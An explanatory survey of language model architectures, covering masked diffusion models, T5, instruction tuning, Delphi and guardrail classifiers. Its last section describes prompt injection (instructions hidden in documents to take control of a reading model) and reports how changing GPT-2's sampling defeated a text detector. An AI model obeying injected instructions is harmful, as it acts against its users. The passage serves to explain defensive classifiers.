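XLNet seems to have had very little direct use in safety work. The main studies of training on human preferences, from the 2019 experiments with GPT-2 to InstructGPT and DPO, all fine-tuned decoders instead. RoBERTa was more useful, and OpenAI built its detector for GPT-2's text on it. The permutation objective is still worth understanding because a newer family of text generators trains on almost the same objective.

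### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model starts with a row of MASK tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order. The name comes from image generators that learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Masked diffusion models use masking instead of noise.

For each training text, the program draws a masking rate t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and masks each token with probability t. The model then predicts the masked tokens. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, give the loss as

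loss = −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃), summed over the masked positions i

averaged over texts, rates and masks, where x̃ is the masked text. The factor 1/t stops the heavily masked texts from dominating. At a rate of 0.15, a 512-token text has about 77 masked tokens, each with a weight of 6.7. At a rate of 0.9 it has about 461, each with a weight of 1.1. The weights add up to about 512 in both cases.

BERT's loss is the same sum with the masking rate fixed at about 15 per cent, so *Simple and Effective* (2024) describes the diffusion loss as a weighted average of BERT-style losses. *Simplified and Generalized* (2024) gives a similar formula. Varying the rate matters for generation because a model writing from scratch has to make its first predictions with almost everything hidden, which BERT isn't trained to do. Diffusion models also avoid the mismatch that concerned Yang and colleagues, because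 they work with MASK tokens in normal use as well as in training.

### Why random masks amount to shuffled orders

*Probabilistically Masked Language Model Capable of Autoregressive Generation in Arbitrary Word Order* (Liao, Jiang and Liu, 2020) proved that masked-token prediction with a uniformly random masking rate is equivalent to the permutation objective. For a given set of m hidden tokens in a text of n tokens, the proof calculates how much weight each objective gives to predicting one of the hidden tokens.

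In a random order, exactly m tokens remain hidden at only one step. All sets of m tokens are equally likely to be hidden at that step, so the chance of a given set is 1/C(n, m), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m tokens from n. The next target is equally likely to be any of the m, so the weight is 1/(m × C(n, m)).

In masked diffusion, a rate of t hides exactly this set with probability tᵐ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵐ. Including the factor 1/t and averaging over all rates gives

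∫₀¹ (1/t) tᵐ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵐ dt = (m − 1)! (n − m)! / n! = 1/(m × C(n, m))

The weights are identical. For example, when "bank" is the only hidden word in the six-token sentence, the weight is 1/6, and "bank" comes last in one-sixth of the orders. Liao and colleagues divided by the number of masked tokens instead of by t, which changes the total only by a constant factor.

The equivalence applies to the full permutation objective, but XLNet was trained to predict only the last sixth of each order, which corresponds roughly to masking rates between 0 and 1/6. XLNet's two-stream network can also train on many steps of one order in a single pass, whereas a masked model needs a new pass whenever the set of visible tokens changes.

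Liao and colleagues trained their model alongside a BERT and a GPT, all the size of the smaller BERT, on the same text for the same number of updates. They then fine-tuned and tested the models on two collections. On long Wikipedia articles, their model reached a perplexity of 19.3 from left to right, compared with 21.2 for GPT and 23.1 for BERT. In random orders, their model reached 21.3 and BERT reached 25.5. On a collection of single sentences, GPT did much better, reaching 24.3 compared with 35.2 for the better version of the new model. Liao and colleagues suspect that the filler tokens used to pad short sentences disturbed the models that attend in both directions.

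Generating text one position at a time is therefore slow. Filling several positions in one step is faster but brings back BERT's independence problem, so the model could write "New Angeles". Practical systems compromise by filling in the positions where the model is most confident and leaving the others for later steps. (A flexible order also matters for refusals, which in left-to-right models depend heavily on the first few tokens.)

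### Where masked diffusion came from

Masked diffusion is mathematically linked to XLNet, but that does not mean it descended from XLNet. Nie and colleagues trace their method to work on discrete diffusion that began in 2021. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, also dates the first attempts to apply diffusion to language to 2021, after its success with images. Dieleman adds that researchers had already explored generating text in any order, though not as a form of diffusion.

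BERT is more likely than XLNet to be an ancestor of modern text diffusion models. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) calls these models' methods of corrupting text "direct descendants" of BERT's masking and random token swaps, and also mentions ELECTRA's plausible replacements. XLNet seems instead to share older influences with diffusion models. Yang and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both cite earlier any-order models, including MADE, a 2015 relative of NADE.

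### Diffusion models in 2026

Most language models still generate text from left to right, but several diffusion models are now in use. iLLaDA, which Nie and colleagues released in June 2026, is the closest to the method described above. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, using masked diffusion from the start. To write a reply, it adds a block of MASK tokens after the prompt, predicts them all, keeps the most confident predictions and repeats until the block is full.

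The base iLLaDA model averaged 63.9 on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Qwen2.5 7B, a left-to-right model from 2024 trained on 18 trillion tokens, averaged 63.3. After instruction tuning, iLLaDA averaged 67.1 and Qwen2.5 averaged 77.1 on a slightly different set of tests. Nie and colleagues attribute much of that gap to Qwen2.5's reinforcement learning, which iLLaDA lacked. Standard preference training is awkward for masked diffusion models because PPO and DPO need the probabilities of replies, and the masked diffusion loss gives only a bound on them. Researchers have developed versions of reinforcement learning for these models, but Nie and colleagues left them for future work.

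iLLaDA kept improving through twelve passes over the same 25 billion tokens of instruction data. Nie and colleagues cite other studies in which diffusion models got more out of repeated text than left-to-right models did. One likely reason is that each pass hides different tokens, so the same text becomes a new exercise. This fits the data efficiency that Yang and colleagues had claimed for shuffled orders.

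The main commercial attraction of diffusion is speed. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, from September 2026, reports that the company's latest model generates 1,107 tokens per second. Inception compares the model's quality to that of cheaper models from the big laboratories, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and believes it is the largest diffusion language model yet trained. The announcement gives no details of the training objective, so it is unclear whether Mercury 2.5 is a masked model.

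DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, starts from a block of 256 random tokens rather than masks. At each step it predicts the whole block, keeps the predictions with the least uncertainty and replaces the others with new random tokens. A block takes about 12 steps on average. Most recent diffusion language models use masks, according to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026). A standard masked model can't change a token once it has filled it in, whereas DiffusionGemma can still change any token in the current block. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that random-token models often write better text than masked ones when limited to a few steps, despite having worse perplexity.

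Google made DiffusionGemma by fine-tuning Gemma 4, a left-to-right model with 25 billion parameters, on less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4 was trained on. DiffusionGemma can still generate from left to right, so researchers can compare diffusion with left-to-right generation using the same weights. The table gives scores on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), a mathematics competition (AIME 2026) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

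| Model | Science | Mathematics | Programming | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 73.2 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 1,479 |
| DiffusionGemma, left to right | 79.8 | 84.2 | 71.4 | 204 |
| Gemma 4 | 82.3 | 88.3 | 77.1 | 303 |
| Mercury 2 | 75.2 | 91.7 | 79.4 | 600 |

(Google measured Mercury 2's speed through its public service and the others on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Gemma 4's speed includes a technique in which the model drafts a few tokens ahead and then checks them.)

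DiffusionGemma is about five times as fast as Gemma 4 but less accurate, and it closes part of the accuracy gap when it writes from left to right. Its weights came from a model built for left-to-right generation, so this does not prove that left-to-right generation is better in general. Mercury 2 beat Gemma 4 on two of the three tests.

The speed advantage also depends on how many requests the model handles at once. Generating text left to right for one user leaves most of a chip idle, and diffusion uses that spare capacity. At about 32 simultaneous requests, the standard Gemma 4 starts to produce more text in total than DiffusionGemma. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) describes the diffusion model as experimental and recommends the standard Gemma 4 for applications that need the best quality.

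## T5: every task as text in and text out

Google's T5 (Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer) combines a pre-training task like BERT's with a decoder like GPT's. The training program cuts words out of a text, the encoder reads what remains, and the decoder writes the missing words. In fine-tuning, the encoder reads the input for each task and the decoder writes the answer as text, whether it is a translation, a label or a number. Raffel and colleagues wanted to compare existing methods rather than invent a new one, and this single format let them use the same model and loss in every experiment.

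### Span corruption

T5's pre-training task, span corruption, removes 15 per cent of a text's tokens in runs that average three tokens, and replaces each run with a different placeholder. Suppose it removes "bank raised" and "rates" from "The bank raised its rates." (a much larger share than 15 per cent, because the sentence is short). With letters for the placeholders, the encoder reads the first line below and the decoder learns to write the second.

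```
Input:   The (A) its (B) .
Target:  (A) bank raised (B) rates (C)
```

The final placeholder marks the end of the target. The decoder generates the target from left to right and can attend to the whole input at every step. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, summed over the target's tokens. The probabilities in this example are again invented.

| Target so far | Next token | Probability | Loss |
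|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | (A) | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| (A) | bank | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| (A) bank | raised | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| (A) bank raised | (B) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (A) bank raised (B) | rates | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| (A) bank raised (B) rates | (C) | 0.95 | 0.1 |

The losses add up to 6.9. Unlike BERT, T5 can use "bank" when it predicts "raised". It must also predict how long each gap is, because one placeholder can stand for any number of tokens.

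Span corruption saves computation because its targets are short. In a text of 500 tokens, the program removes 75 tokens in 25 runs and puts one placeholder in place of each run, leaving an input of 450 tokens. The target has 101 tokens, made up of the 75 missing tokens, the 25 placeholders and a final placeholder. If the program picked the 75 tokens one by one at random, they would form about 64 runs, and the target would have about 140 tokens. A target containing the complete text would have 500.

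### Labels and numbers as text

For fine-tuning, Raffel and colleagues put a short prefix before each input to identify the task. The table shows four tasks. All the examples except the translation are invented.

| Task | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | translate English to German: That is good. | Das ist gut. |
| Entailment | mnli premise: The bank raised its rates. hypothesis: Borrowing became cheaper. | contradiction |
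| Similarity, from 1 to 5 | stsb sentence1: The bank raised its rates. sentence2: The bank put its rates up. | 4.8 |
| Summary | summarize: (a news article) | (its summary) |

GPT and BERT need a new output layer for each kind of label. T5 writes the label as a word, using the output layer it already has. (Some guardrail classifiers now write their verdicts in the same way.)

People's similarity ratings mostly came in steps of 0.2, so Raffel and colleagues rounded every score to the nearest step and wrote it as text, turning 2.57 into "2.6". This changes the task from predicting a number to choosing among 21 strings. If the right answer is "2.4", the loss treats "2.6" and "4.8" as equally wrong, except for any digits they share with it.

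Some tests ask which noun a pronoun refers to. In one example, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence. The input had asterisks around the pronoun, and T5 had to write "The city councilmen".

Because T5 generates text even for classification tasks, it can give an answer that isn't one of the allowed labels, such as "hamburger" for an entailment question. Raffel and colleagues planned to count such answers as wrong, but their trained models never produced one. They also found that the exact wording of the prefix made little difference, which makes sense because the model trains on thousands of labelled examples of each task and needs the prefix only to tell the tasks apart.

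The format had predecessors. The Natural Language Decathlon, a 2018 benchmark, phrased ten tasks as questions, and GPT-2 could attempt a summary after the prompt "TL;DR:". GPT-2 did this without fine-tuning, whereas T5 was still fine-tuned separately on each task or group of tasks.

### What the T5 experiments compared

The standard model had 220 million parameters, split between an encoder and a decoder that were each about the size of the smaller BERT. It was pre-trained on 34 billion tokens, about a quarter as many as BERT, from a cleaned collection of web pages called C4. Raffel and colleagues changed one feature at a time, so they could have missed features that work well only in combination. They also trained the standard model ten times to measure how much scores vary by chance, and found a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on GLUE.

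Architecture mattered a great deal. The first two columns of numbers in this table are relative to a single twelve-layer stack. The last two are SuperGLUE scores after pre-training to fill in missing tokens or to continue text.

| Architecture | Weights | Computation | Missing tokens | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 2 | 1 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Encoder-decoder, both halves sharing weights | 1 | 1 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
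| Encoder-decoder with half the layers | 1 | ½ | 68.4 | 64.1 |
| Prefix language model | 1 | 1 | 68.1 | 64.9 |
| Decoder | 1 | 1 | 55.0 | 56.5 |

An encoder-decoder can have twice the weights of a single stack for the same computation because each token passes through only one of its two stacks. The extra weights hardly mattered, since sharing weights between the two stacks lowered scores by less than a point. The shared version also beat the prefix language model, which has the same number of weights and a similar mask. Raffel and colleagues take this as a sign that it helps for the decoder to attend to the encoder's output in a separate step.

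In the T5 paper's results on SuperGLUE, training on missing tokens beat predicting the continuation by 3 to 7 points for every architecture except the plain decoder, which did slightly better with continuation. The paper nevertheless concludes that training on missing tokens always works better.

The T5 researchers then compared three broad kinds of pre-training task on the encoder-decoder. Restoring hidden tokens, as BERT does, gave a GLUE score of 83.0, continuing a text gave 80.7, and putting shuffled words back in order (a different task from XLNet's) gave 73.2.

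The details of hiding tokens made much less difference:

- **Amount hidden.** Hiding 10, 15 or 25 per cent of tokens gave GLUE scores between 82.8 and 83.3. At 50 per cent the score fell to 81.3.
- **Length of the runs.** Average lengths of two, three and five tokens all scored between 72.2 and 72.5 on SuperGLUE. Tokens picked one by one scored 71.4, and runs of ten scored 70.4.
- **No placeholders.** Deleting the tokens without marking the gaps raised the GLUE score to 84.4, mostly through one test of whether sentences are grammatical, but lowered the SuperGLUE score to 68.7.

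Raffel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing among these variants by cost, and doubt that more tinkering with them would bring large gains.

The T5 paper also tested whether fine-tuning needs to change every weight. One alternative, adapter layers, freezes almost all of the model and trains small new networks inserted into each layer. Another, Howard and Ruder's gradual unfreezing, unfreezes the model one layer at a time.

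| Fine-tuning method | GLUE | SQuAD (exact answers) | English to German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 83.3 | 80.9 | 27.0 |
| Gradual unfreezing | 82.5 | 79.2 | 26.7 |
| Adapters, 512 units wide | 81.5 | 79.2 | 23.5 |
| Adapters, 32 units wide | 80.5 | 79.3 | 13.8 |

Fine-tuning all of the model's weights worked best. But on SQuAD, training only very small adapters came within two points of full fine-tuning, so a small number of new weights can change a model's behaviour considerably if the new task is narrow.

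Because all tasks share one format, training on many at once only requires mixing their datasets. The difficulty is the proportions, since a huge dataset would crowd out the small ones. Raffel and colleagues capped each dataset's size at K when calculating how often to draw from it:

share of task m = min(eₘ, K) / Σₙ min(eₙ, K)

where eₘ is the number of examples for task m. With K = 3,000, the program draws from a dataset of 30,000 examples twice as often as from one of 1,500, instead of twenty times as often.

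A model trained on the whole mixture, with no separate fine-tuning, scored 81.4 on GLUE, about 2 points below the standard recipe. Fine-tuning it on each task closed nearly all of the gap. In another version, the researchers left one task out of the mixture and used it only for fine-tuning. The average GLUE score was 82.0, so training on other tasks did little to hinder learning a new one.

### T5 at 11 billion parameters

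For the final models, Raffel and colleagues switched to span corruption, mixed labelled tasks into the pre-training and trained on about a trillion tokens.

| Parameters | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 77.4 | 63.3 |
| 220 million | 82.7 | 76.2 |
| 770 million | 86.4 | 82.3 |
| 3 billion | 88.5 | 86.4 |
| 11 billion | 90.3 | 88.9 |
| Best previous result | 89.4 | 84.6 |

The largest model set new records on 18 of 24 tasks and came within a point of the human score on SuperGLUE. (The DeBERTa paper later reported a slightly higher SuperGLUE score for T5, 89.3.) The model set no records in translation, possibly because its pre-training text was all in English.

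Model size mattered most, but other changes also helped. Training the standard 220-million-parameter model on a trillion tokens, about thirty times more text than before, raised its SuperGLUE score by 2.5 points, from 71.4 to 73.9. The other changes chosen through the paper's comparisons added another 1.7 points, bringing the score to 75.6.

### From prefixes to instructions

A prefix such as "mnli" is meaningful only to a model already trained on that task. A model trained with ordinary instructions as prefixes might be able to follow new ones. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google tested this in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) and called the method instruction tuning.

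"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" started with a decoder of 137 billion parameters and 62 existing datasets. For each dataset, the researchers wrote ten templates that described the task in plain language, such as asking whether a film review is positive. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a review. For questions with fixed answers, they listed the permitted answers after the question. Without the list, a model might divide its probability among many ways of saying "yes", so that "no" scored higher than any one of them. T5's influence is documented in the formula for mixing datasets, which they took from the T5 paper, with a cap of 3,000 on the number of examples that counted towards a dataset's share of the mix.

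Wei and colleagues sorted the datasets into twelve groups so they could test the resulting model, FLAN, on tasks it had not been trained on. For instance, before testing on entailment, they trained a version without entailment data. They also left out paraphrase data because it is so similar. The table compares FLAN with the model it started from and with GPT-3, all tested without worked examples in the prompt.

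| Unseen task | Before instruction tuning | GPT-3 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 21.2 | 35.5 |
| OpenBookQA, science questions | 41.8 | 57.6 | 77.4 |
| RTE, entailment | 73.3 | 63.5 | 78.3 |
| Winogrande, what a pronoun refers to | 68.3 | 70.2 | 67.3 |

With the best template for each task, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It gained little or nothing over the original model on tasks like Winogrande that amount to completing a sentence, which the original model had already been trained to do in pre-training.

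Training on many tasks might have produced the same improvement without the instructions. To test this, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same datasets with other kinds of input. The scores are averages over four groups of unseen tasks.

| Input in training | Input in testing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 55.2 |
| Names of the task and dataset | Names of the task and dataset | 47.0 |
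| Names of the task and dataset | Instructions | 46.6 |
| Text only | Instructions | 37.3 |

The names, which are much like T5's prefixes, did clearly worse. They did better on entailment, but largely because of one test with only 56 examples. So wording, which had hardly mattered for T5, mattered a lot once the model had to handle a task it had not been trained on.

A second group tried the same idea on T5. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, an 11-billion-parameter T5 fine-tuned on prompts that volunteers had written for many datasets. T5 first needed extra training to continue text, because span corruption had taught it only to fill gaps. On eleven unseen datasets, T5 with only this extra training scored 43.2 per cent, barely above the 41.7 expected from guessing, while T0 scored 62.5. According to the survey *Evolution of Natural Language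 Processing Technology* (2023), T0 often beat models up to 16 times its size.

The two studies disagree about what makes the method work. T0's developers stress using many different prompts. For FLAN, more datasets helped a lot, but ten templates per dataset were hardly better than one. FLAN's method also made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, and Wei and colleagues suggest that small models used up their capacity on the training tasks. That can't be a general limit, because Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, fine-tuned a 4.8-billion-parameter decoder on T0's data and its score on unseen tasks rose from 42.4 to 51.4.

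Google then trained T5 on a bigger collection of 1,836 tasks and on examples of step-by-step reasoning. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) dates the result, Flan-T5, to late 2022. It came in sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

Instruction tuning gave later assistants their basic form, in which a user describes a task in ordinary words and the model carries it out, but it was not enough to make a good assistant. OpenAI's labellers strongly preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 data, probably in part because academic datasets mostly have short answers that a program can check, while customers ask for emails, stories and advice. InstructGPT's developers collected their own instructions and replies, so FLAN and T0 are better described as parallel work than as its basis.

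The format also makes refusals easy to teach, because a refusal is text that a model can learn to write in reply to an instruction, with no special label or output layer. Wei and colleagues did not train FLAN to refuse anything, but they warned that instruction-tuned models take less data and expertise to use, which could increase the risks along with the benefits.

### Delphi and moral judgements as text

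T5 can be trained to output any string as a label, including a moral judgement. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a model based on T5 that reads a description of an everyday situation and writes a short judgement of it. Delphi was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdworker judgements from four existing sources. These sources covered social norms, everyday moral questions, short stories that call for a moral choice, and statements that express social biases such as racism and sexism. Delphi's developers used the crowdworkers' answers unchanged.

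Delphi's accuracy measures how often its answers match those of the people who labelled the data or checked the results. Even a perfect score would show only that it could predict their opinions. Its developers therefore presented it as a descriptive model of what people judge to be right or wrong.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response published the following month, rejected that description. It argues that Delphi is in practice "an inconsistent model of normative ethics" because it issues verdicts on what people should do. It also objects that the Norm Bank contains judgements unrelated to morality, and that averaging many individuals' views produces contradictions because people disagree. At best, it argues, Delphi approximates the views of the people who supplied its data.

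The objection about averaging is hard to answer, and the output format made the problem worse. A reply such as "It's wrong" omits who thought so and how many disagreed. Leaving this out was a choice, because the text-to-text format allowed for such detail. T5 had already learned to write similarity scores, and a model could likewise learn to write that 60 per cent of a certain group disapproved. Such replies would have suited the descriptive aim better, though they would not have shown whether the majority was right.

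Reward models also reduce the judgements of a particular group of labellers to one answer. This raises the same difficulty, but less visibly, because the answer is a score used in training that users never see.

### Why most large models became decoders

Encoder-decoders did best in T5's experiments, yet GPT-3 and most large models after it were decoder-only. Wang and colleagues suspected that the best design depended on how people would use the model. In the T5 experiments, researchers had fine-tuned a model for each task, while users of GPT-3 wrote a prompt.

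They trained six models, each on 168 billion tokens of C4 and with about the same amount of computation. The encoder-decoders had 11 billion parameters and the others had 4.8 billion. They tested the models without worked examples, before and after fine-tuning on T0's mixture of tasks, using two sets of tests. The broader set covers about 30 datasets with prompts in the style of GPT-3's, and random guessing scores about 33 per cent on it. The other is T0's own set, which covers 11 datasets, and random guessing scores about 42 per cent on it.

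| Architecture | Pre-training task | Broad tests, before | Broad tests, after | T0's tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Next token | 44.2 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Prefix language model | Continuation | 43.5 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | Continuation | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Decoder | Span corruption | – | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Prefix language model | Span corruption | – | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | Span corruption | – | 51.3 | 60.6 |

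Before fine-tuning, the GPT recipe was the best. Wang and colleagues left out the pre-fine-tuning scores for span corruption because early versions of those models did little better than guessing. After fine-tuning, the T5 recipe was the best, leading the GPT recipe by 9 points on T0's tests but by less than 1 point on the broad ones. T0's tests measure performance on unseen tasks more cleanly, since a few of the broad datasets were also in the fine-tuning mixture. But the tasks in T0's tests also seem to suit encoder-decoders better than the other tasks do, even when given the broad tests' prompts.

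With next-token prediction, the model also had the advantage of learning from every token. It learned from about half the tokens with continuation, where the opening of each text serves only as context, and from 18 per cent with span corruption.

Wang and colleagues also found a way to produce both a good text generator and a good model for fine-tuning with about 1.3 times the compute of training one. They took the pre-trained decoder, let it attend in both directions within the input, and trained it on span corruption for another 51 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, it scored 54.9 on T0's tests, compared with 52.1 for a decoder trained on next-token prediction for the same number of extra tokens.

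Few developers took this up. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attributed the shift to decoders mostly to the success of the GPT models, not to any failure of the encoder-decoder. The team, at Google DeepMind, built an encoder-decoder called RedLLM with the improvements that decoders had gained since T5, and compared it with a decoder at five sizes from 150 million to 8 billion parameters. This time both designs had roughly equal numbers of parameters. Each model processed 1.6 trillion tokens in pre-training and was then trained on the FLAN collection of instructions. RedLLM pre-trained by taking the first half of each text as input and predicting the second half, so it was trained to predict only half as many tokens as the decoder.

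The table gives average scores on 13 tasks for the 8-billion-parameter models, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Before tuning, no examples | Before tuning, with examples | After tuning, no examples | After tuning, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedLLM | 20.0 | 35.1 | 59.7 | 61.3 |
| Decoder | 31.1 | 43.4 | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| Decoder, tuned with two-sided attention to the input | – | – | 63.0 | 62.5 |

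RedLLM was far behind as a base model and slightly ahead after instruction tuning, which matches the pattern in the 2022 result. The lead was not consistent, since at 2 billion parameters the decoder scored 53.8 without examples and RedLLM scored 50.2.

In the last row, the decoder overtook RedLLM when Zhang and colleagues let it attend in both directions within the prompt during instruction tuning. Much of the encoder-decoder's quality after fine-tuning seems to come from this attention mask, which a single stack can also use. The separate stacks mainly offer speed. At equal size, the decoder needed about twice as much computation in training, and RedLLM also processed more examples per second when in use.

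For a given amount of training computation, decoder base models almost always predicted text better than RedLLM, especially with larger compute budgets. That is a strong reason for a laboratory to choose a decoder, because pre-training has traditionally been the largest expense. Decoders were also more stable in training, and RedLLM needed an extra normalisation step to keep it from failing. But RedLLM's predictions held up better on texts much longer than those it had trained on. The decoder's predictions became sharply worse beyond about 4,000 tokens, twice its training length, while RedLLM's declined smoothly.

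Decoders are probably better suited to conversation too. In a decoder, the vectors for earlier tokens don't change when someone adds text at the end, so a chatbot can store them and process only the new message. An encoder with two-sided attention has to process the whole conversation again if the new message becomes part of its input.

These experiments stop at 8 billion parameters and do not include the reinforcement learning used to train today's assistants. They show that encoder-decoders were a reasonable option that the field largely stopped exploring, but not that one would match the best current decoders.

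### Encoder-decoders in 2026

Google still builds encoder-decoders, but now makes them from existing decoders. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) describes the method, which starts both halves with the weights of Gemma 2, a decoder-only model. The encoder's attention is changed so that each token can attend to text on both sides of it, and the decoder gets new layers that attend to the encoder's output. This avoids most of the compute needed for pre-training. The two halves can also differ in size, so that a large encoder reads the input and a small, fast decoder writes the answer.

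Its successor, *T5Gemma 2* (2025), starts from Gemma 3. Following T5, it uses a single set of token vectors for the encoder's input, the decoder's input and the output layer, which saves many parameters in a small model. It also merges the decoder's two kinds of attention into one step, in which each output token attends to the input and to the output so far. This makes the decoder more like Gemma 3's and makes it easier to reuse Gemma 3's weights.

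*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (October 2026) compares models that turn structured data into prose. It includes three small T5Gemma 2 models, the largest with 4 billion parameters each in its encoder and decoder. T5Gemma 2 and the original T5 are the only encoder-decoders in the study. The others are decoder-only models with up to 550 billion parameters, apart from GPT-5, whose architecture OpenAI has not disclosed.

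*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, likewise reports that decoders have largely replaced encoder-decoders for general use, but that encoder-decoders keep an advantage in tasks that turn one text into another, clearly separate one. Translation and summarisation are examples. The standard tools from the model-sharing company Hugging Face still load an encoder-decoder by default for both, according to *A technical curriculum on language-oriented artificial intelligence in translation and specialised communication* (2026).

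## Classifiers that screen prompts and replies

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, or they can screen its prompts and replies with a guardrail classifier. The system can then decline to answer a flagged prompt or withhold a flagged reply. Because a guardrail is separate, developers can update it without retraining the main model. Most guardrails are either encoders like BERT or decoders like GPT, and the choice affects their cost, their speed and what they miss.

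### Early filters built on encoders

Websites were filtering abusive comments long before chatbots needed screening. To detect such comments, developers fine-tuned BERT and related models on comments that people had labeled as toxic or harmless.

Such a filter can pick up misleading patterns from those comments. Suppose 60 per cent of the training comments containing the word "gay" are abusive, compared with 10 per cent of comments overall. The word then predicts abuse in the training data, so the filter may give a high score to "I am a gay man". Dialect causes a similar problem if labellers mistake ordinary African American English for rudeness. Gehman and colleagues cite research that found both faults. A filter with these faults removes harmless comments by people who are often targets of abuse.

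One remedy is to train on pairs of examples with similar wording and opposite labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guardrails from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the example of pairing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the model doesn't treat "make" as a sign of danger.

OpenAI's RoBERTa-based detector of GPT-2 text was another early encoder classifier. Solaiman and colleagues first tried a classifier based on counts of words and word pairs, which was right 74 per cent of the time on text that the largest GPT-2 had sampled from its whole vocabulary. The RoBERTa detector was right about 95 per cent of the time, but its accuracy depended on how GPT-2 had chosen its tokens. A model can draw from its whole vocabulary, from only the 40 most likely tokens, or from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total (nucleus sampling).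 The table shows the accuracy of two RoBERTa detectors, both trained and tested on the largest GPT-2's output.

| GPT-2 text used in training | Tested on whole vocabulary | Tested on top 40 | Tested on nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | 50% | 99% | 73% |
| Nucleus sampling | 94% | 96% | 96% |

Half the test passages were human-written, so 50 per cent accuracy is no better than guessing. Changing one setting of the generator defeated a detector that had seemed nearly perfect. Short passages were also harder to classify, and accuracy passed 90 per cent only when passages reached about 70 words.

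More recently, developers have used encoders to detect prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains instructions meant to take control of the model that reads it. The company Protect AI fine-tuned DeBERTaV3 for this purpose, and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is another small encoder for the same job. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, tested both on harmful content in general. The average F1 scores were only 32.5 and 35.7 out of 100. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags:

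F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

These low scores show that a narrow classifier cannot replace a general one. They do not mean that the detectors fail at their own task, because a plainly worded harmful question contains no injected instructions.

### Four designs

Current guardrails differ in what they take as input, how much they compute and when they give an answer.

| Design | Input | Computation | Output |
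|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with a label layer | Prompt, with or without the reply | One pass, with attention in both directions | A probability for each label |
| Decoder that writes a verdict | Written policy, prompt and reply | One pass over the input, then one step per token of the verdict | Text such as "unsafe", often with a category |
| Decoder that scores each token | Prompt, then the reply as it appears | One step per token of the reply | A label after every token |
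| Linear probe | Internal vectors of the model that is answering | One weighted sum per token | A score after every token |

LeanGuard, a recent example of an encoder with a label layer, is a fine-tuned version of the 395-million-parameter ModernBERT (Na, 2026, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*). The encoder turns the whole exchange into one vector. Three small output layers then decide whether the request is harmful, whether the model complied or refused, and whether the reply is harmful. The separate labels matter because a harmful request can get a safe reply, such as a refusal.

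LeanGuard's labels are fixed in training. GLiNER Guard, a family of encoders with 145 to 209 million parameters, takes the names of the labels as input along with the text, so a developer can supply new ones, though the models don't always apply them accurately. Minko and colleagues tested the models on sorting bank customers' messages by purpose, which the models had not been trained to do. The two smaller versions were right 1 and 8 per cent of the time, and the largest, which started from a more general model, was right 59 per cent.

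Decoders that write a verdict use the text-to-text format. Meta's Llama Guard, a decoder of about 7 billion parameters fine-tuned to classify conversations, established this approach in 2023. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion parameters, also judges text against a written policy. The generative version of Qwen3Guard, for example, receives a description of the task, the policy, a list of harm categories, the conversation and the required answer format. It then writes a safety level, a category and, for replies, whether the reply was a refusal. Developers can also use the probability a model assigns to the word "unsafe" as a score and choose how high it must be before the system acts.

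### Scoring a reply as it appears

Chatbots usually display a reply while they are still generating it, so a classifier that checks only the finished text may flag it after the user has read it. Qwen3Guard Stream, the other version of Qwen3Guard, is a decoder with extra output layers that label the prompt once and the reply after every token. It can store its vectors for earlier tokens, so it processes each token only once. A guardrail that classifies complete texts would have to reprocess the text from the beginning at every check. If it checked a 320-token reply every 32 tokens, it would process 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 reply tokens, compared with 320 for the streaming version.

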